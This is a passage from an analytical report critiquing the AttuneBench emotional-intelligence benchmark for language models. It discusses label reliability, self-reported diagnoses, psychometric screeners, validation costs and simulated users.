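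| Models predict what happened better than what participants wanted | Preference labels contain more mistakes | High |
| Romantic relationships are the hardest topic | Omissions, old events and few conversations | High |
| Models track emotions less well for people with a diagnosis | Wrong groups, tagging habits and few participants | Very high |

Pareto reports that all 11 models were better at predicting what happened than at predicting what participants wanted, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. It concludes that a model can read a conversation accurately and still miss what the user wanted.

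A difference in label quality could have the same effect. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on questions about both observed behaviour and preferences. If 5 per cent of the behaviour labels are wrong, it will score 86 per cent on those questions. If 11 per cent of the preference labels are wrong, as the one-person retest suggests, it will score about 81 per cent on those. The five-point gap would be well within the reported range, even though the model was equally good at both tasks. Preference labels are plausibly less reliable, since participants could look at a reply to see whether it asked a question but had to decide for themselves whether they had wanted one.

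Participants' tiredness could similarly explain the late decline. Average accuracy on observed behaviour fell from 86.6 per cent in the first third of conversations to 83.2 per cent in the last. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that changes of topic or growing ambiguity made later turns harder for the models. But participants also labelled those turns near the end of a long session. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a rise in wrong labels from 5 to 9 per cent would lower its score by about three points. Having participants label the turns in random order would help separate the two explanations, although they would have to keep rereading earlier parts of the conversation.

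## What would independent psychometric instruments add?

Independent instruments could show which participants probably belong in a diagnostic group and set a lower limit on how reliable their emotion labels are, but they can't confirm what anyone felt. A check adds more when it differs more from the original question, because a second questionnaire can repeat the first one's errors.

### Three ways a check can be independent

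The easiest way to check whether a participant has depression is to give them a second, different questionnaire on the subject. This would catch a box ticked by accident or a badly worded question, but someone who plays down their problems on the first questionnaire will probably do so on the second.

The researcher could also change the method, for example by arranging a clinical interview, requesting medical records, observing behaviour or measuring heart rate. Or they could ask an informant, someone who knows the participant well, such as a partner or parent.

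These options differ in how much they rely on the participant's own account. In a clinical interview, a professional judges the answers, but most of the evidence still comes from the participant. A medical record depends on what the participant once told a doctor, though not on their mood this week. A partner may notice that someone has stopped sleeping without knowing why.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske explained how to use such differences to test a measure. Measures of the same thing should agree even when the methods are very different, which is called convergent validity. A measure should also agree less with measures of other things, which is called discriminant validity. Testing both requires at least two traits and at least two methods. These invented correlations show why:

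| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two depression questionnaires, both answered by the participant | 0.70 |
| A depression and an anxiety questionnaire, both answered by the participant | 0.60 |
| A depression questionnaire and a clinician's rating of depression | 0.40 |
| A depression questionnaire and a clinician's rating of anxiety | 0.25 |

The participant's answers about depression match their answers about anxiety (0.60) better than they match a clinician's view of their depression (0.40). Much of the 0.70 agreement therefore comes from how people fill in questionnaires, or from a general distress that both questionnaires measure. The 0.70 alone doesn't show that the questionnaires measure depression well.

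Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of the variation in each questionnaire's scores reflects real differences in depression, 30 per cent reflects habits such as choosing mild answers, and 30 per cent is chance. The habits affect both questionnaires, so the two correlate at 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. If 40 per cent of the variation in a clinician's ratings also reflects real differences but none reflects these habits, the ratings correlate with either questionnaire at only 0.40.

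### Interviews and informants as checks

Clinicians don't always agree either. In the *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada* (2013), Regier, Narrow and colleagues had two clinicians separately interview the same patients, using their ordinary clinical approach. For adults, agreement beyond chance was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Agreement is usually higher with structured interviews, because every clinician asks the same questions. A benchmark team that paid for one interview per participant would probably get better labels than self-report provides, but they would still be uncertain.

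Informants are most useful for things they can see. *Assessment of Adult Psychopathology* (Achenbach, Krukowski and colleagues, 2005) combined studies in which adults and people who knew them answered matching questionnaires. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.68 for substance use but 0.43 for problems such as anxiety and low mood. Informants are particularly useful for ADHD, because a parent may remember childhood symptoms better than the participant does.

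### The questionnaires AttuneBench already has

Cross-validation here means checking one measure of a person against another. Lubrano and colleagues left cross-validation with "independent psychometric instruments" out of their first release, yet every participant completed seven standard questionnaires, with 43 questions in total:

| Questionnaire | Subject | Questions | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
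| Ten-Item Personality Inventory | Five broad personality traits | 10 | In general |
| WHO-5 | Well-being | 5 | Past two weeks |
| AQ-10 | Autistic traits | 10 | In general |
| ASRS-6 | ADHD symptoms | 6 | Past six months |
| PROMIS Depression-4 | Depression symptoms | 4 | Past seven days |
| PROMIS Anxiety-4 | Anxiety symptoms | 4 | Past seven days |
| PROMIS Sleep Disturbance-4 | Sleep problems | 4 | Past seven days |

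Four of these instruments cover conditions that applicants could tick on the application form. The team could have compared each reported diagnosis with the matching score, but the paper contains no such comparison.

The team had personality, well-being and symptom scores but used them for a different purpose. In the small pilot with outside annotators, they tested whether annotators made better predictions for participants whose scores were similar to their own. Only two of the three annotators had full scores, which left 14 annotator-conversation pairs, and the team found no reliable effect.

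The word "independent" may explain the apparent contradiction. All seven questionnaires are self-reports, so they are only weakly independent of the application form. If Lubrano and colleagues meant a clinician's assessment or medical records, they are right that they had nothing to compare. But comparing the form with the questionnaires would still have been informative, and with 11 participants it would have taken very little work.

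The questionnaires have also had little influence on the published results. Pareto writes that they enable comparisons between subgroups, but the diagnostic groups in the paper come from the application form. On the earlier project page, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, one participant's words are captioned "Diagnosed anxiety", with no indication that the diagnosis is self-reported.

Other researchers could quickly compare participants' questionnaire scores with their reported diagnoses if the individual scores are available. Lubrano and colleagues list "psychometric summaries" among the data they release, but don't specify whether these include each participant's score on each questionnaire. If the scores aren't included, the team could publish a short table showing how many participants in each group scored above each screener's threshold.

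The scores could also replace the diagnostic groups in some analyses. Varbanov and Overton (2025) tested whether a clinical diagnosis adds anything to self-reported trait severity by comparing matched groups of 38 people with and without a diagnosis, for both ADHD and autism. AttuneBench is too small for such a comparison, but its team could plot how accurately models tracked each participant's emotions against that person's anxiety score. With 11 participants, a correlation would need a magnitude of at least 0.60 to be significant at the usual threshold.

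Participants filled in the profile once, before their conversations began, so a seven-day depression score from that week may not describe how someone felt by their fiftieth conversation. Repeating the four questions every week would fix this.

### How accurate are the screeners?

Researchers describe a screener's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Both can vary greatly depending on who is tested.

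| Screener | People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQ-10 | Adults with an autism diagnosis and a comparison group | 88% | 91% |
| Autism-Spectrum Quotient | Adults referred to a specialist autism clinic | 77% | 29% |
| ASRS-6 | Part of a US national survey sample | 69% | 99.5% |

The AQ-10 figures come from Allison, Auyeung and Baron-Cohen (2012), who chose the ten questions from the longer Autism-Spectrum Quotient that best separated autistic people from others. In *Predicting the Diagnosis of Autism in Adults*, Ashwood, Gillan and colleagues (2016) ran a harder test on 476 adults whom doctors had referred for suspected autism. Specialists diagnosed 73 per cent of them as autistic, but scores on the quotient did not significantly predict who received a diagnosis. Of those who scored below the threshold, 64 per cent were autistic. Generalised anxiety also seemed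 to raise people's scores, which would be a problem for AttuneBench because many of its reported diagnoses are of anxiety or depression.

The ASRS-6 uses six questions from an 18-question ADHD scale covering inattention and hyperactivity (Madsen, Kuppa and Parra, 2025, *The Brain, Body, and Behaviour Dataset*). Kessler, Adler and colleagues published the figures in the table in 2005. In the 2007 study that AttuneBench cites, they tested the screener on 668 members of an American health plan. It separated people with and without ADHD well overall, but when the same people repeated it, their scores correlated at only 0.58 to 0.77. At the Italian clinic described earlier, where everyone already suspected ADHD, patients' own symptom ratings barely distinguished those with ADHD from those without.

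The PROMIS forms are different because their purpose is to measure how severe symptoms are. A score of 50 is the average for American adults, and each 10 points is one standard deviation. A researcher can use the forms as screeners by choosing a threshold, but the sensitivity and specificity then depend on that choice. The validation study that AttuneBench cites, by Kroenke, Yu and colleagues (2014), tested the depression and anxiety forms on primary care patients with chronic pain. Pain can affect sleep, mood and worry, so a threshold that works for these patients may not suit AttuneBench's participants.

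### The chance that a positive screen is right

Even an accurate screener can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of them have the condition. Let *p* be the share of people who have it, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The chance that someone with a positive result has the condition is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If 1 per cent of adults are autistic, a group of 1,000 adults would include 10 who are autistic. Based on the original figures for the AQ-10, the screener would flag about 9 of them, along with about 89 of the 990 who are not autistic. Only about 9 of the 98 people with a positive result, or 9 per cent, would be autistic.

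The result is very different when there is already good reason to believe someone is autistic:

| Chance of autism before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (an adult picked at random) | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% (a source where half the claims are false) | 91% | 12% |
| 98% (a reliable registry) | 99.8% | 87% |

The last row matches the earlier registry in which 98 per cent of members could prove their diagnosis. Someone from such a registry who scored low on the AQ-10 would still have an 87 per cent chance of being autistic, so moving them to another group would be a mistake. The screener is most useful when the self-reports are doubtful, but that is also when people have the most reason to lie. Someone who falsely claims to be autistic can easily guess how to answer ten questions about autism.

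Small differences in specificity also greatly change how often a positive result is right. If 4 per cent of adults have ADHD, a positive ASRS-6 result is right about 85 per cent of the time at the published specificity of 99.5 per cent. If the specificity were 95 per cent, it would be right only about 36 per cent of the time.

If none of AttuneBench's six participants with no reported diagnosis were autistic, there would still be about a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.91⁶) that the AQ-10 would flag at least one of them. A careful team would treat such a result as a reason to arrange an interview.

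### When a score and a diagnosis disagree

A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the participant reported something false. Someone whose doctor diagnosed depression three years ago may be taking medication that works. They would be telling the truth if they ticked "Depression" on the form and answered "never" to a PROMIS question about how often they felt hopeless in the past seven days.

| | High symptom score | Low symptom score |
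|---|---|---|
| Reports a diagnosis | The answers are consistent, though one habit or lie could explain both | Successful treatment, recovery, a missed case, a doctor's mistake or a false report |
| Reports no diagnosis | An unidentified condition, a different condition, a bad week or a false alarm | The answers are consistent, though the person may be hiding symptoms |

Mismatches between reported diagnoses and test scores are more informative for lifelong conditions. A low AQ-10 score in someone who reports autism can't be due to recovery, although the test could easily have missed a real case. For depression and anxiety, it may be more useful to know whether the person had symptoms when they held the conversations. If models misread people because low mood changes how they write, the current symptom score should predict the models' errors better than the diagnosis does. If the scores made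 no difference, a more likely explanation would be some lasting feature of the people with diagnoses, or of how they use the tags.

None of the seven questionnaires screens for obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, though applicants could report either. The profile asked whether participants had recently experienced a traumatic event, but many people go through trauma without developing a disorder, and some develop one long after the event.

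### Giving the profile to the models

AttuneBench's Omniscient mode, which gives models the participant's profile and first mood ratings, could have provided indirect evidence that the profiles are accurate. If a participant's personality and symptom scores are accurate, a model given those scores should predict the participant's labels better than it would without them.

The 11 models averaged 52.3 on the composite both with and without the information. Some models scored slightly higher with it. AttuneBench's *Compare Models* page lists a rise from 52.8 to 53.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 54.3 to 55.0 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.86 points.

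But the scores with the profile come from only 25 conversations, while the scores without it come from all 200. If the 25 were harder than average, the profile could have helped without any visible improvement. They may have been harder, because all 11 models became less accurate at predicting participants' answers about what the original model had done, falling from 84.7 per cent on average to 81.8 per cent. A personality score should not affect how well a model notices, for example, whether a reply contained a question, so either these conversations were harder in that respect or the extra text distracted the models.

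Average scores on Emotion VA, which gives credit for near misses, rose from 0.259 to 0.277, so the profile or the mood ratings may have helped the models judge emotions. Opus 4.7 gained the most. Its exact emotion score rose from 0.140 to 0.194, and its accuracy in choosing the preferred reply reached 0.695, the highest of any model in any mode. Lubrano and colleagues attribute this to the profile, but the choice of conversations could also have contributed.

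The team could settle this by comparing each model's scores with and without the profile on the same 25 conversations, since it already has both sets of results. It could also test the models with another participant's profile. If the wrong profile worked as well as the right one, the models would not be using information specific to the person. The original test cost $154 for all 11 models on 25 conversations, so running it on all 200 should cost about $1,200.

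Even if a profile clearly improved models' predictions of the tags, that would not prove the profile was true. Someone who describes themselves as calm in the questionnaire may also avoid the tag "nervous", whatever they feel. The profile would then help models predict the tags because both contain the same error.

### What a check could establish for each kind of self-report

Documents can be used to check a participant's age, education and country, so those answers don't need a psychometric instrument. A clinician's letter can establish that someone diagnosed the participant with a condition. A structured interview can establish whether the participant meets the criteria now, and often whether they did in the past. A team studying how people with depression talk to chatbots needs the interview more than the letter.

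Researchers can check attitudes against behaviour. Participants stated whether they had used language models for emotional conversations before, and their chatbot account history could confirm that. But they would have to hand over some of their most private conversations to confirm one answer on a form. Asking the same question twice would be a weaker but far less intrusive check.

An informant could help check a participant's account of past events. For example, a friend could confirm that the participant lost their job two years ago and not last week. The participant would first have to let the researchers contact the friend, who may not know about the study.

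The best check on reported preferences is a choice that has consequences for the participant. AttuneBench's participants compared replies after the conversation was over, so their answers could not affect it. A future version could show two replies during the conversation and continue from the one the participant picks. If participants' later ratings often contradicted these choices, the ratings would be less convincing as evidence of what they wanted, though participants could still choose carelessly during the conversation.

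Feelings are the hardest case. Suppose participants rate how nervous they are on AttuneBench's scale and then, a moment later, mark it on a sliding scale as well. Let *r* be the correlation between the two measures, and let *R* be the known reliability of the sliding scale. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the reliability of the original rating is at least

*r*² / *R*

If the correlation *r* between the original rating and the independent instrument is 0.5, and the instrument's reliability *R* is 0.8, the original rating has a reliability of at least 0.31. Its reliability could be higher, because the two scales may measure slightly different things. However, the 0.31 limit will be too high if the errors in the two scales are correlated, which is likely when one person answers both within a minute.

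A habit of choosing mild answers doesn't affect physiological signals such as sweating, which researchers can record alongside ratings. For example, *Data from: Objective autonomic signatures of tinnitus and sound sensitivity disorders* contains people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant sounds were, together with their pupil size, skin conductance and facial movement.

However, these signals don't identify specific emotions. Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as fear. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues combined 202 studies of bodily responses to emotion and found no distinct pattern for each emotion. The signals would probably correlate weakly with participants' ratings, so they would set only a weak lower limit on the ratings' reliability. At a correlation of 0.3 with a signal whose reliability is 0.7, the formula gives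 a minimum reliability of 0.13 for the ratings.

If the sensor showed no response when a participant tagged "scared", the researchers still wouldn't know whether the tag was wrong or the fear was too mild to detect. Sensors might also make people more self-conscious. They would be most useful for comparing groups. If tags and sensor readings matched equally well for people with and without diagnoses, that would count against the idea that people with diagnoses use the tags less precisely.

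### What a validation study would involve

The cheapest useful step would be to have a clinician interview AttuneBench's existing 11 participants. Assuming a rate of $150 an hour and two hours per participant for the interview and notes, this would cost $3,300, plus the participants' pay. The interviews could correct the groups behind the benchmark's most vulnerable finding, though they couldn't show how accurate self-reported diagnoses are in general. They would have to include the six participants who reported no diagnosis, since any of them could have an unidentified condition.

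A larger study could estimate error rates in participants' self-reports. The team might recruit 120 adults, half of whom report a diagnosis, and collect five conversations from each. Clinicians who don't know what participants reported would interview all 120, and a second clinician would rate recordings of 30 interviews to measure agreement between clinicians.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
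| Clinical interviews | 120, at two hours and $150 an hour | $36,000 |
| Second ratings | 30, at one hour and $150 an hour | $4,500 |
| Participants' time for interviews and questionnaires | Two hours each at $20 an hour | $4,800 |
| Informants | One per participant at $20 | $2,400 |
| Conversations and labelling | 600, at one hour and $25 each | $15,000 |
| Total | | $62,700 |

The figures for participants use AttuneBench's own rates, and the total excludes researchers' salaries and ethical review. By comparison, paying participants for the original 200 conversations probably cost between $3,000 and $7,000.

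With 60 people in each group, a confirmation rate of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The study would also have a good chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference between the groups in how accurately models track participants' emotions.

The loss of privacy may be harder to justify than the expense. The team would hold clinical findings on people who had also discussed their marriages and debts in transcripts meant for publication. It could store the findings separately from the transcripts and publish only whether an interview supported each reported diagnosis. It would also need a plan for interviews that reveal a serious untreated condition or a risk of suicide.

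Checks could also change what people write. Someone who knows that a clinician will assess them may report their diagnosis more carefully but talk less freely to the chatbot. To measure the effect of the interview itself, the team could tell everyone about it from the start and randomly schedule it before or after the conversations. If those interviewed first wrote shorter messages or reported more omissions, the interview would be affecting candour. This design wouldn't detect an effect of merely knowing about the interview, since everyone would know.

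Some people would refuse to be interviewed. In the American poll described earlier, those who declined to give their names looked more honest than those who agreed, so excluding everyone who refuses could make the sample worse. The team could instead let them take part without an interview and report their results separately.

### Simulated users with known profiles

A benchmark could avoid these problems by replacing participants with users simulated by language models. The developers write each user's profile, so they know the user's age, diagnosis and secrets exactly. They can also change one fact and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real people.

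Simulated patients make it possible to study dishonesty directly. In *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 377 simulated psychiatric interviews in which patients could be frank, conceal symptoms or exaggerate them. The simulated patient filled in self-rated scales, and a simulated clinician completed separate ratings after the interview. The system identified the severity of the condition correctly in 76.2 per cent of cases when the clinician tracked suspicious answers and followed them up, compared with 50.3 per cent when it used a fixed list of questions.

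Zhang and colleagues knew the right answers more precisely than anyone could with real patients, but only within their simulation. They built their profiles from interviews with real people and those people's scores on a depression questionnaire, which is itself a self-report. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, they had a language model infer the labels.

Even an exact profile may not come across in the conversation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues simulated 90 conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using ten profiles that each set a level of suicide risk and openness. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They agreed well on whether the chatbot had responded safely, but gave mixed ratings for how realistic the users were and how well the intended risk and openness came across. If a profile specifies high risk but a clinician reading the transcript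 sees low risk, a model scored against the profile would lose points for making the same reasonable judgement as the clinician.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, compared 14 simulations of patients with depression with conversations between humans:

| | Humans | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
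| Still describing a problem without much reflection | More than 40% throughout the first 16 turns | Most had moved on by about the third turn |
| Emotionally neutral messages | About 30–50% at any turn | Almost none after the first turn |
| Variety of vocabulary | Lower, with large differences between people | Higher, with small differences between patients |

Larger models were not reliably more realistic. When 20 mental health professionals compared conversations from simulations ranked far apart, their majority choice matched the ranking 92 per cent of the time. But the human conversations were acted or crowdsourced, so this comparison doesn't show how real patients talk.

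These differences matter because AttuneBench tests emotional intelligence, and its hardest cases probably include people who say little, hint at what they feel or don't understand their own feelings. A simulated user who explains every feeling at length would make the task much easier.

Better instructions make simulated patients more realistic, but only up to a point. For *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to write detailed profiles and rules for natural writing. Models given these instructions wrote messages closer to those of psychologists playing the same patients than models given simpler instructions did. But the models often turned a profile into a caricature, such as a lawyer with a traumatic old case who always sounded ominous. Adding more rules made all the patients sound alike. The simulated patients also shared too openly and accepted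 suggestions too readily.

Emotion labels pose a more basic problem. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, a benchmark with 500 simulated therapy clients, models rate how intense a client's emotions are at each stage of therapy. The benchmark scores these ratings against those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also wrote the conversations, so a high score means that a model agrees with Claude about the emotions of clients that Claude itself created. AttuneBench's labels come from people reporting their own feelings, though those reports may be mistaken.

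Simulations based on real people still rely on self-report. EmoHarbor's simulated users start from participants' own descriptions, and *Twin-2K-500* provides survey answers from more than 2,000 people for building digital copies of them. The dataset's developers also study when those copies lose individual differences and drift towards stereotypes.

Simulated users are better suited to testing the scoring method than to replacing participants. A team could generate conversations with known labels, then add errors the method is prone to, such as having one group use fewer emotion tags or removing a fact that explains a user's reaction. If two groups that the models understood equally well then showed a gap as large as AttuneBench's, the team would know that tagging habits alone could produce it.
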